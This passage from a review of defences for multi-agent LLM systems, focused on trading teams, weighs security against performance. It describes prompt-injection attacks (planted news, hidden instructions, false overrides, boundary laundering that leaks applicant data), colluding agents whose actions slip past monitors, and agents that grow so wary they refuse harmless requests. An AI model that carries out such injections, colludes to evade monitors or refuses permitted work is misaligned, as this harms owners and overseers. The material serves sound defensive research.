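Using more varied agents helped somewhat. The correlation between agents from different model families was 0.40, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2 independent ones. In a separate test, giving agents that shared a model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, raised the effective number from about 1.6 to 2.1 without reducing accuracy. This is encouraging for trading teams, which already assign roles. But at a correlation of 0.40, the formula implies that even a very large group of agents would be worth at most 2.5 independent ones.

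These figures may not carry over to trading. Begin and colleagues tested models of up to 70 billion parameters on questions about common misconceptions, which models may tend to get wrong together. They also measured ordinary mistakes, not shared vulnerability to a planted report. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, similarly concludes in general terms that agents' agreement overstates the evidence when they share models or sources. It adds that a limit on the fraction of bad members means little unless someone controls who can join. A firm controls who joins its own team but not who joins a market.

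Correlated errors make adding agents to outvote the fooled ones less effective, but that doesn't mean security takes few resources. An owner also may not need voting at all. A hard limit on position size requires no extra agents, and it restricts the damage from a bad decision however many agents were fooled.

The two formulas are theorems, so experiments can't refute them, but they can show that the formulas don't matter in practice. If a team with no spare agents could prevent large losses from a compromised member without giving up returns, security would not require redundancy. The objection about correlated errors would weaken if adding agents that share a model reduced attack success about as fast as it would if their errors were independent. Na and colleagues' results give little reason to expect this, since their majority-vote team lost nearly all its lead over buy-and-hold when some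 of its news was fake.

### Closing a channel can lose useful information

Attacks spread between agents through the same messages that carry their work. If every channel an attacker can use also carries something useful, closing any of them makes the team worse at its job. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that agents need free-form language to handle a wide range of tasks, but that it also allows new kinds of attack.

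In an experiment with ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software, the experimenters had every message reworded before delivery to disrupt secret signals between colluding agents. The number of fully successful attempts to build a small game fell from 15 out of 50 to four, or to three when the rewording took context into account. The defence made the team much less useful, and some secret signals could still get through.

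An agent can also close a communication channel by refusing to believe the messages it receives. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that if any teammate might secretly be malicious, each agent's best response may be to stop cooperating. The general warning in Peigné and colleagues' experiment had a similar but milder effect.

Rewording and general suspicion affect every message, whether or not the task needs it. A designer who knows the task can be more selective. One way is typed messages, in which the sender fills in fixed fields, such as a share's name, a direction and a confidence level, and ordinary software rejects anything else. Another is least privilege, the old security principle of giving each part of a system only the access it needs. A news analyst doesn't need to place orders, so removing its access to the broker doesn't make the team less efficient.

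Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe a travel-planning assistant with layered defences. One layer converts free-form requests into a fixed format, another withholds personal data that the task doesn't need, and a third checks each proposed action. These defences cut leaks of private data from 70% to under 2% and attacks that deleted calendar entries from 45% to zero, while the assistant could still carry out complex tasks. This example is enough to refute the claim that closing a channel always reduces efficiency.

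A typed message can carry more useful information than free text. In the TradingAgents log, a required field for the count the sentiment score was based on would have given the other agents a reason to ignore the score.

Trading is a harder case than travel planning because the agent's action is supposed to depend on what strangers write. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also describe CaMeL, a design in which one model plans the task from the user's request and a second model, with no access to tools, reads untrusted text. CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections in a standard test and performed about as well as an undefended system. But they acknowledge that the approach has difficulty when the plan depends on the data, as it does when an agent reads the news to decide whether to buy or sell. Typed messages don't solve this either, because a field that reports a bankruptcy can hold a false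 report as easily as a true one. The designer could disconnect the news feed, but Wang and Saxena argue that the reason people use these agents is that they act on incoming information without waiting for the owner.

Fixed formats may also reduce performance in ways that ordinary tests miss. They work well for events the designer expected, but may have no field for an unprecedented one. Comparing typed and free-form teams on rare events would test this. If the typed teams did just as well, that would be evidence against even the weaker claim that restrictions reduce performance on unusual tasks. If they did worse, the travel-planning result would seem to depend on its tasks being predictable.

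### The firm that pauses pays for everyone's safety

The last argument is about who pays for security. It applies a standard idea from economics, the externality, which is an effect on other people that a decision-maker has no financial reason to consider:

1. A firm that pauses its agents when prices fall sharply, or caps their trades, gives up some profit.
2. The pause also protects other traders, because the firm's agents add less to the selling that others react to. Nobody pays the firm for this.
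3. Each firm chooses the amount of security that maximises its own profit.
4. Firms therefore choose less security than would be best for the market as a whole.

Wang and Saxena describe how the harm can spread from one firm to another. If agents sell automatically once their losses reach a set level, the first sales lower the price, which pushes other agents past their own loss limits, and their sales lower it further. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues classify such cases as social dilemmas, in which each participant does what is best for itself and everyone ends up worse off.

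Let c be the cost of a defence to the firm, b its benefit to that firm, and e its benefit to everyone else. The firm buys the defence if b is greater than c, but the market gains if b + e is greater than c. Suppose a freeze costs a firm $100,000 a year in missed trades, saves it $60,000 in expected crash losses, and saves other traders $200,000. The market would gain $160,000, but the firm would lose $40,000, so it doesn't install the freeze.

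Here security makes the market more efficient, but some people bear the cost while others benefit. If the argument is right, a firm that measures the security tax only on its own accounts will overstate the cost to the market.

The main objection is that b may be large. In Wang and Saxena's simulated crashes, the owners of the agents that sold at the bottom bore losses themselves. An owner whose agent stays out of a panic over a fake report avoids those losses even if no other firm pauses. The incentive to stay out is weaker when the news might be true, since the first to sell then gets the best price. It is stronger for a large firm, because selling by its agents would drive down the value of its own holdings.

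A regulation that applies to every firm also removes the competitive disadvantage of pausing. Wang and Saxena note that conventional algorithmic trading already has such rules. In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. In the European Union, RTS 6 requires trading firms to check orders before sending them and to be able to cancel all unexecuted orders at once. These rules might not stop a panic, however, because an agent that sells shares it already owns might not exceed any credit limit.

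If the argument is right, unregulated firms will install weaker freezes and caps than would minimise losses across the market. The argument would be wrong if they chose roughly the loss-minimising level, or if firms that paused their agents earned at least as much as their competitors over a period that included both calm markets and crashes.

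## Controlled experiments on cooperating teams

Researchers have measured the drawbacks of defences mostly on teams that run a simulated laboratory, browse the web or write software, not on teams that trade. These settings are easier to control than a market because a researcher can fix the task, change one defence and count the results. A trading team's profit also depends on price movements.

### The laboratory experiment

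The security tax takes its name from an experiment in which Peigné and colleagues simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. Atlas managed the project, Deng was the robot engineer, and the other five had specialist roles. Each agent took messages from a queue, reasoned about them in private notes, and wrote to other agents or ran code.

Every run began with a legitimate research assignment for Atlas. After the team had processed two messages, the experimenters sent a malicious instruction to one of the five specialists, chosen at random. The instruction was meant to make the team carry out a reaction that would blow up the laboratory. The experimenters never sent it to Atlas, because Atlas had authority over the others, or to Deng, which would probably have obeyed at once without spreading it. The run ended when an agent ordered the reaction, when the agents stopped writing to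 each other, or when they reached the message limit.

In one run without a defence, the agents reworded the instruction each time they passed it on. The specialist that received it told a colleague that an urgent customer job took priority over everything else. The colleague suspended its own project and told Atlas. Atlas then asked Deng to get the robot ready and follow the agreed safety procedures, and Deng ran the code. A filter that searched for the original wording would have missed the later versions, which also looked more trustworthy because the last one came from the manager and mentioned safety.

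The researchers tested four defences and gave each one to every agent on the team:

- **Passive instructions** were a general warning in the agent's prompt to beware of suspicious messages.
- **Active instructions** also told the agent to stop malicious instructions from spreading.
- **A passive vaccine** was a false memory in which the agent had received a malicious request and refused it.
- **An active vaccine** was a false memory in which the agent had refused and then warned its colleagues.

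The vaccines described situations unlike the real attack, such as a request to send the laboratory's microscope to a particular address. So any protection had to come from the agent generalising from the example.

For each model and each defence, the researchers ran the simulation 36 times, using 12 versions of the malicious instruction three times each. Robustness is the share of runs without an explosion. To measure cooperation in a separate experiment, they took 30 agents from undefended runs, each with a history of seven messages, added a defence, and gave each agent six harmless but odd requests. A language model judged whether the agent complied.

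These are the averages over five OpenAI models:

| Defence | Robustness | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The security tax, measured as lost cooperation, was 34.8 points for passive instructions and 26.4 for active ones. The vaccines had no measurable tax. Active vaccines were also the most robust, so neither kind of instruction is on the security-efficiency frontier.

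The evidence on how the defences affect cooperation is stronger than the evidence on how well they protect. Each robustness figure comes from 180 runs, and active vaccines beat active instructions by only four runs. Passive vaccines prevented 12 more explosions than no defence, which could be chance, but the gap in cooperation between vaccines and instructions is far too large to be chance. Despite finding "no measurable tax", the experiment could have missed a loss of two or three points with 900 trials for each defence, and perhaps more, because the trials reused the same six requests and 30 histories.

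The false memory reduced cooperation less than the warning did. One plausible explanation is that a general warning leaves the agent to decide what counts as suspicious, and it may include requests that are merely odd. The false memory, or "vaccine", gives the agent a specific example of a harmful request, which a harmless one may not resemble. Peigné and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

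### The tax depends on the model

The averages hide large differences between models. In this table, each cell gives robustness first and cooperation second:

| Model | No defence | Active instructions | Active vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86.1% / 91.7% | 66.7% / 87.8% | 80.6% / 95.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.1% / 64.4% | 100% / 42.8% | 91.7% / 62.8% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 80.6% / 97.8% | 91.7% / 74.4% | 97.2% / 97.2% |
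| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 80.6% / 91.7% | 100% / 16.7% | 94.4% / 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.0% / 92.2% | 80.6% / 77.8% | 86.1% / 90.6% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's robustness fell from 86.1% to 72.2% with passive instructions and to 66.7% with active ones. The larger fall amounts to seven runs out of 36, so it might be chance. It could also be a real effect, because some of the malicious messages that circulated in the laboratory posed as emergency warnings, and an agent watching for danger might take those more seriously.

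The August version of GPT-4o is the clearest case where the loss of cooperation was avoidable. Passive instructions, active instructions and passive vaccines each prevented every explosion. Cooperation fell from 91.7% to 26.1% with passive instructions and to 16.7% with active ones, but stayed at 91.7% with the vaccine. However, the same vaccine did not protect GPT-4o mini, where half the attacks succeeded with or without it.

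The two versions of GPT-4o were released three months apart under the same name. Active instructions reduced cooperation by 23 points in the older version and 75 points in the newer one. A firm that measured this loss on the older version and then switched to the newer one could have badly underestimated it.

### When a warning is worth its cost

On average, active instructions bought 11.1 points of robustness for 26.4 points of cooperation. Whether that is a good deal depends on how often unusual requests are malicious. Let p be that share, L the loss from a successful attack, and c the value of carrying out a harmless odd request. Ignoring computing costs, the instructions are worth having if:

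p × 0.111 × L > (1 − p) × 0.264 × c

which is the same as:

L ÷ c > 2.4 × (1 − p) ÷ p

If half of all unusual requests are malicious, the defense is worthwhile when a successful attack does at least 2.4 times as much harm as wrongly refusing a request. The threshold rises to about 21 times if a tenth are malicious, and about 235 times if one in a hundred is. A laboratory might well accept the defense even at one in a hundred, because an explosion would do far more harm than 235 refused requests. At that same rate, if a trading team loses $500 whenever an agent wrongly refuses an unusual hedge, a successful attack would have to cost the team about $118,000 to justify the defense.

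The required ratio also depends on the model. When one request in a hundred is malicious, it is about 47 for GPT-4o mini and about 380 for the August version of GPT-4o. No ratio is high enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo, because the instructions reduced both robustness and cooperation.

All these figures compare active instructions with no defence. An owner who can use active vaccines doesn't need the calculation, because on average they did better on both measures.

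### Weaknesses of the experiment

The cooperation rate is only a proxy for how well a team works together. Peigné and colleagues didn't test whether wary agents also refuse routine requests, or whether the laboratory finished its research. One refusal might not matter if another agent does the work, but it might stall the whole project if no other agent can.

The robustness figure has a related problem, because a run counts as robust if it ends without an explosion, even if it ends because the agents stop writing to each other. A team whose agents became too suspicious to keep working would therefore get a perfect robustness score.

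Running the two experiments separately probably matters most for the vaccines. In the cooperation test, the agents' histories came from teams with no defence, and the researchers assumed that adding the defence afterwards would make no difference. But an active vaccine teaches an agent to warn the others. If every agent in a team had one, a single false alarm could make all the others wary. The test could not detect this effect because it put one request to one agent, so the vaccines' tax could be higher in a working team than the test measured.

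It is also unclear how much of the tax depends on agents working in teams. Yang and colleagues argue in their review that a result counts as a multi-agent security effect only if interaction between agents changes the outcome or the protected property depends on interaction. The robustness results plausibly meet this standard, since the attack spread through several agents. The cooperation results do not meet it, because a lone assistant with the same warning in its prompt might have refused just as often. Giving the same requests to agents with no colleagues would settle the question.

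Finally, the attacks were simple. All 12 instructions had the same goal, and nobody adapted them to get past a vaccine. The newest model tested dates from August 2024. Today's models might be much better at telling odd requests from harmful ones, in which case a warning would reduce cooperation less, but the experiment didn't test them.

### Later tests of warnings and vaccines

Nobody seems to have repeated the laboratory experiment directly. The closest later test is in the ORBIT framework, where Hagag and colleagues also put security warnings in agents' prompts but measured the effect on ordinary tasks instead of odd requests. In one set of tests, a user asked a team of browsing agents to do something harmful. With the model Qwen3-235B, a warning cut the attack success rate from 36% to 7%, while the share of harmless tasks completed went from 94.2% to 94.1%. GPT-5.4 completed slightly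 more harmless tasks with the warning than without it. With only about 50 harmless tasks in each condition, the tests could have missed a loss of several points, but not one as large as in the laboratory experiment.

The two results are compatible. An ordinary browsing task contains little that would make a wary agent suspicious, so a warning may barely affect performance on routine work but greatly reduce it on unusual requests. That would be a problem for a trading team, because the most valuable unusual request might be a risk manager's order to sell everything at once, which an attacker might also request.

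In ORBIT's coding test, described earlier, a warning did little to stop a compromised agent, while the monitor and guardian stopped most attacks with no detectable loss of performance. In the browser test, the two defences may have reduced performance: Qwen3-235B completed 49 of 52 harmless tasks with no defence, 44 with the monitor and 43 with the guardian. The margins of error overlap, but the coding result is not enough to assume that a monitor will leave performance unaffected in other settings. Neither the monitor nor the guardian helped against colluding agents, because each agent's actions could look harmless on their own.

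Work on vaccines has moved towards making them spread. *Cowpox* (2025) describes a "cure" for agents that process images. The cure passes from agent to agent much as the infection does, and agents that have it resist infection. In experiments with 1 to 16 defending agents, having more defenders made it more likely that one would identify an infected agent.

*Agent-Native Immune System* (2026) warns that malicious agents could spread harmful vaccines to other agents, and that an immunised agent can still take part in a compromised group. Peigné and colleagues avoided the first risk by installing the vaccines themselves before each run. A firm that controls its whole trading team could do the same, but agents in an open market have no common owner to install them.

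### Protecting the messages between agents

Warnings and vaccines both rely on an agent recognising an attack. CaMeL, the design in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text, instead limits the effects that text can have. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested this design in teams and found that a team is not secure even if every agent in it uses CaMeL.

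Their counterexample was a team of three agents. One read a database of job applicants, a coordinator had the results summarised, and a third sent the summary to a member of staff. The researchers hid a malicious instruction in the database. The first two agents handled it as data, so it couldn't change their plans. But the coordinator then included the summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user and also sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

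The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another. To prevent it, they split each message into two parts. One part holds the instruction, and the software rejects it if it contains anything derived from a tool's output. The other holds data that the receiving agent's planning model never sees.

Across 949 attacked tasks for each of five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% when each agent had its own protection, and zero when the messages were also split. Part of the security cost was measured on a separate benchmark of multi-step professional tasks with no attacks. Protecting the agents individually lowered task success there by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and splitting the messages lowered it by a further 3.2. Most of the measured security cost therefore came from securing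 each agent rather than the communication between them.

The defence reduced task success less for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They lost 13.4 points from individual protection and less than one more from the split messages. But they also had the least to gain, since undefended attacks succeeded 0% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 1.5% of the time against Fable 5. The benchmark understates how much a design that rules out a whole class of attack is worth against an adaptive attacker, because the benchmark's own attacks don't adapt to their target. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's 0% as immunity and note that stronger, adaptive attacks have succeeded against every frontier model tested.

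Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces performance vary widely. In other tests it performed almost as well as an undefended system, but *AgentSys* (2026) reports that it more than halved success on harmless tasks. The AgentSys defence, which manages what enters an agent's memory, let through 0.78% of attacks and completed slightly more harmless tasks than the undefended system. Good protection therefore did not require a large loss of performance in that test, although only CaMeL stopped every attack.

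Some of the variation may come from how carefully researchers set CaMeL up. CaMeL writes its plan before seeing any tool's output, so it needs the output format in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to the tool descriptions to get reasonable results. If an evaluation leaves it out, the measured security tax will include performance lost to missing documentation.

The split messages stop untrusted data from adding new actions to a trading team's plan, but a false report can still trigger a sale that the plan already allows.

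### Choosing among ten answers

CaMeL protects agents from hostile text, but it doesn't help much if one of the agents is working for the attacker. Wang and colleagues address this problem in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*. Their teams had a manager and four specialist roles, with ten agents in each role answering independently. The experimenters made two of the ten agents in one role malicious. These two could coordinate their answers and refine them by repeatedly testing them on a copy of the system.

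With the usual ways of combining answers, attack success reached 100% in some cases. In the hardest setting for the attackers, they didn't know the other agents' answers, the rule for combining them or the manager's model. Even then, 61% of attacks produced a wrong result when the manager of a news team simply summarised the ten answers. The researchers' similarity-based rule, SecMAS, kept attack success near zero in all five fields tested, including finance, even when the attackers knew everything.

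SecMAS converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures how similar each pair of answers is. With m agents, of which at most f are malicious, an answer's score is its total similarity to the m − f − 2 answers closest to it. SecMAS selects the answer with the highest score. With ten agents, two of them malicious, each answer is scored against the six closest to it. The two attackers can copy each other, but each attacker's answer must still resemble at least five honest answers to score well.

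The paper also proves a guarantee. Suppose every honest answer has a similarity of more than 1 − ε to the correct one, where 1 means identical in meaning. Then the winning answer, even if it is malicious, has a similarity to the correct one of more than:

1 − C² × ε, where C = 1 + 2 × √((m − f − 2) ÷ (m − 2f − 1))

For ten agents and two attackers, C² is about 10. If the honest agents' answers are all within 0.02 of the correct one, the winning answer's similarity to the correct one is at least 0.80. If they are within 0.05, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.49, which might not rule out a seriously wrong answer. In the tests, SecMAS did much better than the guaranteed minimum.

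With no attack, SecMAS matched the alternatives, but they also had ten agents in each role. The comparison therefore leaves out the cost of running 40 specialists instead of four. The security tax of SecMAS is small for an owner who already runs 40, but it may be very large for anyone who would have to add them.

The guarantee also assumes that honest agents are nearly always right. Wang and colleagues tested questions with known answers, where honest agents tend to agree. Whether to buy a share usually has no known answer when the decision is made, and honest analysts may disagree for good reasons. The rule would then choose the most typical opinion and discard that of a lone analyst who had noticed something important. If a planted story had fooled most of the honest agents, the rule would choose an opinion based on that story.

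### Dividing the work differently

Reorganising a team of agents can change how secure it is, even if the owner adds no defences. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, compared 13 ways of organising agents, varying their roles, their topology and how much of each other's work they could see. The attacker was a malicious user who openly asked the system to do something harmful, and the tasks took place in a web browser, a coding environment and a desktop computer. For a trading firm, this is closer to a customer asking a broker's agents to manipulate a price than to a planted news story.

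The study's main model was GPT-4o. These are some of its results in the browser:

| Organisation | Harmful tasks completed | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10% | 92.9% |
| Planner and executor, one step at a time | 3% | 92.9% |
| Planner and two specialists | 38% | 95.2% |
| Planner and four specialists | 31% | 97.6% |
| Four specialists in a chain | 16% | 95.2% |
| Four specialists, peer to peer | 7% | 81.0% |
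| Four specialists, peer to peer, shared memory | 8% | 97.6% |

In the stepwise design, the executor performs one action and then returns control to the planner. Each specialist can use only some of the browser's tools. With four specialists, for example, one opens pages, one fills in forms, one scrolls and one clicks.

The team with two specialists completed one more of the 42 harmless tasks than the stepwise team, which is not a meaningful difference. It also completed 38 of 100 harmful tasks, while the stepwise team completed three. Someone who looked only at the harmless tasks could therefore choose the less safe design. The stepwise team probably needs more model calls, though, because it consults the planner after every action.

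Splitting a task can hide its purpose. Suppose a customer wants to mislead other traders by placing large orders and cancelling them before they execute. An agent that receives the whole request can see its purpose. But if a planner divides the request, it tells one specialist to place an order and another to cancel one, and each instruction is routine. Hagag and colleagues argue that no agent in such a team assesses the task from beginning to end.

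This can't be the whole explanation, because the planner sees the full request. A single agent refused 75% of harmful browser tasks at the planning stage, but a planner with two specialists refused 40%. The researchers suggest that planners break tasks down without evaluating whether they are safe. If so, the planner leaves that judgement to specialists who don't have the information to make it. Checking the whole request before dividing it might solve the problem with little extra work, but the study didn't test dedicated defences.

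In the peer-to-peer team, each agent could see the overall goal. The team completed only 7% of harmful tasks, but it also completed fewer harmless ones than any other team in the table. Its lower success on harmless tasks seems to have come from poor coordination rather than greater security. When the researchers let the agents see each other's full history, harmless success rose from 81.0% to 97.6% and harmful completion stayed about the same.

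These results vary with the model and the task, so they don't establish a general design for a safe team. With four of the other five models, the stepwise design completed about 10 to 19 percentage points fewer harmless browser tasks than a single agent did, and harmful completion didn't clearly fall. GPT-5.4 completed no harmful tasks in either arrangement, so its harmless completion fell from 97.6% to 85.7% with no measurable gain in security. In the coding environment, the stepwise design raised GPT-4o's success on harmless tasks from 58% to 70%, but also raised its completion of harmful tasks from 9.4% to 25.0%.

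A planner with four specialists was the riskiest of the three topologies on browser tasks but the safest on coding tasks. A chain of agents that passed work from design to coding, review and testing completed 42.5% of harmful coding tasks. Hagag and colleagues think these handoffs made a harmful request look like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents. GPT-5.4 completed almost no harmful coding tasks in any topology, so the choice of topology may matter much less when the model refuses reliably.

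It is hard to say which design feature caused these changes. Yang and colleagues recommend varying one feature at a time where possible, because a change in architecture often alters several things at once. For example, dividing a task among specialists changes both who holds which tools and how much of the task each agent sees. A fairer test of the hidden-purpose explanation would keep the specialists' tools the same and show them the user's full request.

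The desktop tasks provide little evidence about the trade-off, at least for GPT-4o, which completed one of 50 harmless tasks as a single agent and none in any team. With scores this close to zero, even a defence that ruined the team's performance would barely change the results. Low completion of harmful tasks is also hard to interpret, because a system that can barely operate the computer may fail at them for the same reason it fails at harmless ones.

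GPT-5.4 was good enough at the desktop tasks for a drop in performance to be measurable. It completed 42% of the harmless tasks alone and 22% with four specialists. Harmful completions fell from five out of 44 to three, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. An owner who chose the specialists for safety would have lost about half the system's useful work without clear evidence of a safety benefit.

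## Backtests of attacks on trading teams

Backtests can measure the effect of an attack in money. Three studies have used them to test attacks on language-model traders, and two of the studies also compare teams with single agents.

Backtested returns call for some caution even without an attack. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that none fully documented its trading costs or the timing of the information its agents used. It cites a reproduction of TradingAgents on five stocks over a year, in which the Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after. Comparing an attacked run with a clean run over the same days removes some of these problems because both runs share them, but the result still depends heavily on the period chosen.

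### One attack for each role

*Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, by Na and colleagues, covers the widest range of attacks. They modeled a trading team on TradingAgents, ran it on GPT-4.1 models, and had it make one decision a day for each of Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla and Bitcoin. Over the 61 trading days of the first quarter of 2026, it made 305 decisions. The models' training data ended before then, so the models could not have memorized the prices.

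The researchers matched each attack to the role it targeted. An outsider could plant fabricated articles among those the news analyst read, or hide instructions in social media posts. An insider could rewrite the prompt of a researcher or the trader, or insert a message telling the risk manager that senior management had suspended the usual controls. The table gives the share of days on which each attack produced the sale or purchase the attacker wanted, leaving out days when the team would have done so anyway:

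| Attack | Role attacked | Forced sales | Forced purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated news | News analyst | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| Hidden instructions | Social media analyst | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| One-sided persuasion | Researcher | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| Reversed objective | Trader | 18.0% | 13.8% |
| False override | Risk manager | 95.5% | 98.9% |

The risk manager in this team made the final decision, so an attacker who controlled it could ignore everything the other agents had said. If the trader had made the final decision, the trader might have been the weak point. The experiment therefore doesn't support the conclusion that risk managers are easier to manipulate than traders.

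The attacks also used different instructions. The false override pushed the risk manager towards a particular trade. The trader's altered prompt told it to do the opposite of what the evidence supported, and an honest risk manager then reviewed its decision. Na and colleagues suggest that this review may explain the low success rate of the attack on the trader, though they didn't test the idea. The two success rates also cover different sets of days. A decision to hold has no opposite, so the researchers left out days with that decision when they calculated the trader's rate.

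The result is better evidence about the team's design than about its roles. One agent both enforced the safety rules and made the final decision, and nothing after it could catch a mistake. A hard limit outside the language model would at least cap the size of any resulting trade.

Planting more fake news helped the attacker only modestly. When the fabricated share of the news rose from 10% to 40%, the rate of forced purchases rose from 19.1% to 28.4%, and at 80% it reached only 30.6%. Hidden instructions showed no steady increase, with success rates of 24.0%, 19.1% and 26.8%. An attacker who wrote most of the team's news was much less successful than one who could send the risk manager a single message.

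The averages also combine very different results for different assets. When a tenth of the news was fabricated, the attacker forced a purchase on 54.5% of the available days for Microsoft and 4.9% for Tesla. The undefended team never chose to buy Tesla during the quarter, so the attacker had to overcome a strong existing view with a few false articles.

### When one bad vote completes a majority

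To compare topologies, Na and colleagues reduced the team to three analysts, who covered market data, social media and news. They combined the analysts' views in four ways:

- **Majority vote:** at least two analysts must agree on a trade.
- **Hybrid:** each analyst revises its report after reading the others', and the team then averages the reports.
- **Linear:** the analysts work in sequence, each reading what came before.
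- **Centralised:** one decision agent reads all three reports.

They attacked one analyst at a time. The news and social media analysts read corrupted text, as before, while the market analyst received an altered objective. These are the success rates for GPT-4.1:

| Analyst and target | Majority vote | Hybrid | Linear | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, sale | 0.7% | 1.7% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
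| Social media, sale | 1.6% | 4.1% | 10.5% | 21.0% |
| Market, sale | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.0% | 55.7% |
| News, purchase | 44.2% | 14.2% | 41.6% | 23.6% |
| Social media, purchase | 51.2% | 28.1% | 44.8% | 33.2% |
| Market, purchase | 9.5% | 45.1% | 57.8% | 61.6% |

Voting gave almost complete protection against forced sales, but it was the worst of the four designs at preventing purchases forced through the news or social media analyst.

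A purchase needs two votes out of three, so when the fake news misleads one analyst into voting to buy, the team buys only if at least one of the two honest analysts also wants to. At least one did on 44.6% of the days available to the attacker, which explains why the fake news succeeded at almost exactly that rate.

The rule that 2f + 1 agents can outvote f bad ones assumes that all the honest agents give the same answer. These analysts often gave different answers without being faulty, since reasonable analysts disagree about whether to buy a share. A team whose members always agreed would have little reason to vote.

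Voting's success against forced sales has the same explanation. The clean voting team sold only once in 305 decisions, so a misled analyst who voted to sell would rarely have been joined by a second. In a period when honest analysts were often split between selling and holding, forced sales might well have been the easier attack.

When the attacker misled two of the three analysts, the share of days with forced purchases rose to 68.7% for both corrupted news and corrupted social media. Two votes are enough to force a purchase, but a misled analyst doesn't always vote as the attacker wants. This failure was especially common with the altered objective, which forced purchases on only 12.9% of days.

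The pattern also depends on the model. With Qwen3 models, fake news forced sales on 29.0% of days in the hybrid team and 16.7% in the centralised one. Agents reading each other's reports seems to have spread the false story rather than diluted it. Voting still had the lowest rate, at 4.1%. Attacks meant to force purchases succeeded 40% to 94% of the time with Qwen, but these rates come from small samples because the Qwen teams would have bought on most days anyway.

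Na and colleagues repeated a sample of their GPT-4.1 tests three times, and the success rates differed by an average of 4.2 percentage points between repetitions. Some of the smaller gaps may therefore be noise, but the voting reversal is far larger.

### The return break-even

The voting team earned the most when nobody was attacking and lost the most when somebody was. This table shows each GPT-4.1 team's return minus the return from buying and holding the same assets, in percentage points. The attacker was trying to force purchases:

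| Topology | No attack | Fabricated news | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | +12.27 | +0.27 | −0.11 |
| Hybrid | +6.31 | +3.10 | −0.15 |
| Centralised | +5.37 | +1.37 | +3.92 |
| Linear | +4.62 | −0.40 | +0.29 |

A firm worried about fake news might prefer the hybrid team, which lost 3.2 points to the attack while the voting team lost 12. In a quarter with no attack, that choice would cost nearly 6 points, which is its security tax. Let q be the share of trading that takes place under attack, and suppose that returns mix in proportion. The two teams then earn the same when:

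12.27 − 12.0q = 6.31 − 3.2q

This gives q = 5.96 ÷ 8.8, or about 68%. The voting team is the better choice unless fake news affects more than that share of trading, even though its attack loss is nearly four times as large. Against hidden instructions, the hybrid team never outperforms the voting team, and the centralised team does so only when more than about 63% of trading is under attack.

The assumption that returns mix in proportion is reasonable if each quarter is either attacked throughout or not at all. It is poor if the attacks fall on scattered days, because a forced purchase stays in the account until somebody sells it. If an attacker plants fake news on a random tenth of days and succeeds at the average rate of 44%, the chance of forcing at least one purchase of a given asset during the quarter is over 90%. The voting team almost never sold, so a few attacks could cause most of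 the loss.

The source of the 12 points is a more serious problem. Na and colleagues started each asset's account with $100,000 in cash. A buy decision invested all of it, a sell decision turned it back into cash, and a hold decision changed nothing. The clean voting team chose to hold 293 times, buy 11 times and sell once.

Because the team sold so rarely, its account for almost every asset must have stayed in cash until the first purchase, if there was one, and then matched buy-and-hold. The team can only have beaten buy-and-hold by holding cash while prices fell. The attack made it buy earlier, and its returns then followed the market's, which is why both of its results under attack are so close to zero.

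In a rising quarter, the same cautious team would have trailed buy-and-hold, and the same attack would probably have improved its returns. The 68% figure therefore illustrates well how to compare a security tax with an attack loss, but it is weak evidence about whether firms should use voting. Answering that would require backtests over several periods, including some in which prices rose.

The backtest also left out transaction costs, which would probably have widened the voting team's lead when there was no attack. The clean linear team issued 114 decisions to buy or sell and the voting team issued 12, although some of those decisions would have changed nothing.

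### Why changed decisions don't track losses

Na and colleagues also measured how much a single changed decision affected the final value of the $100,000 account. They took the decisions made without an attack, replaced one day's decision with the one made under attack, and recalculated that value.

The false override changed 97% of the available decisions, but the average attempt cost the owner only $43. One-sided persuasion changed about half as many decisions but cost more, at $60 per attempt. Reversing the trader's objective changed 16% of decisions. The median successful attempt lost the owner $85, but a few lucky days brought the average across all attempts to a gain of $40.

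For the other four attacks, the median successful change was worth exactly zero. Changing "hold" to "buy" has no effect if the account is already invested, and neither does changing "hold" to "sell" if it is in cash. When the position changes, the result depends on the next price move, which the attacker in these tests didn't know. The figures also average forced purchases with forced sales, so a loss from one can cancel a gain from the other.

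These dollar amounts don't show that the attacks are harmless, because each one measures a single bad day in an otherwise normal quarter, while the returns in the table above reflect an attack that continued throughout. The test also assumes that the team's orders don't move the price. If they did, an attacker who had taken a position beforehand might profit even if the victim lost very little.

An owner choosing a defence therefore needs to measure both how often attacks succeed and how much money they cost. A defence that halved the number of changed decisions might save almost no money if it blocked only the changes that had no financial effect. A cap on position size could save a lot of money even if it didn't prevent any changed decisions.

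### How the damage grows with the dose

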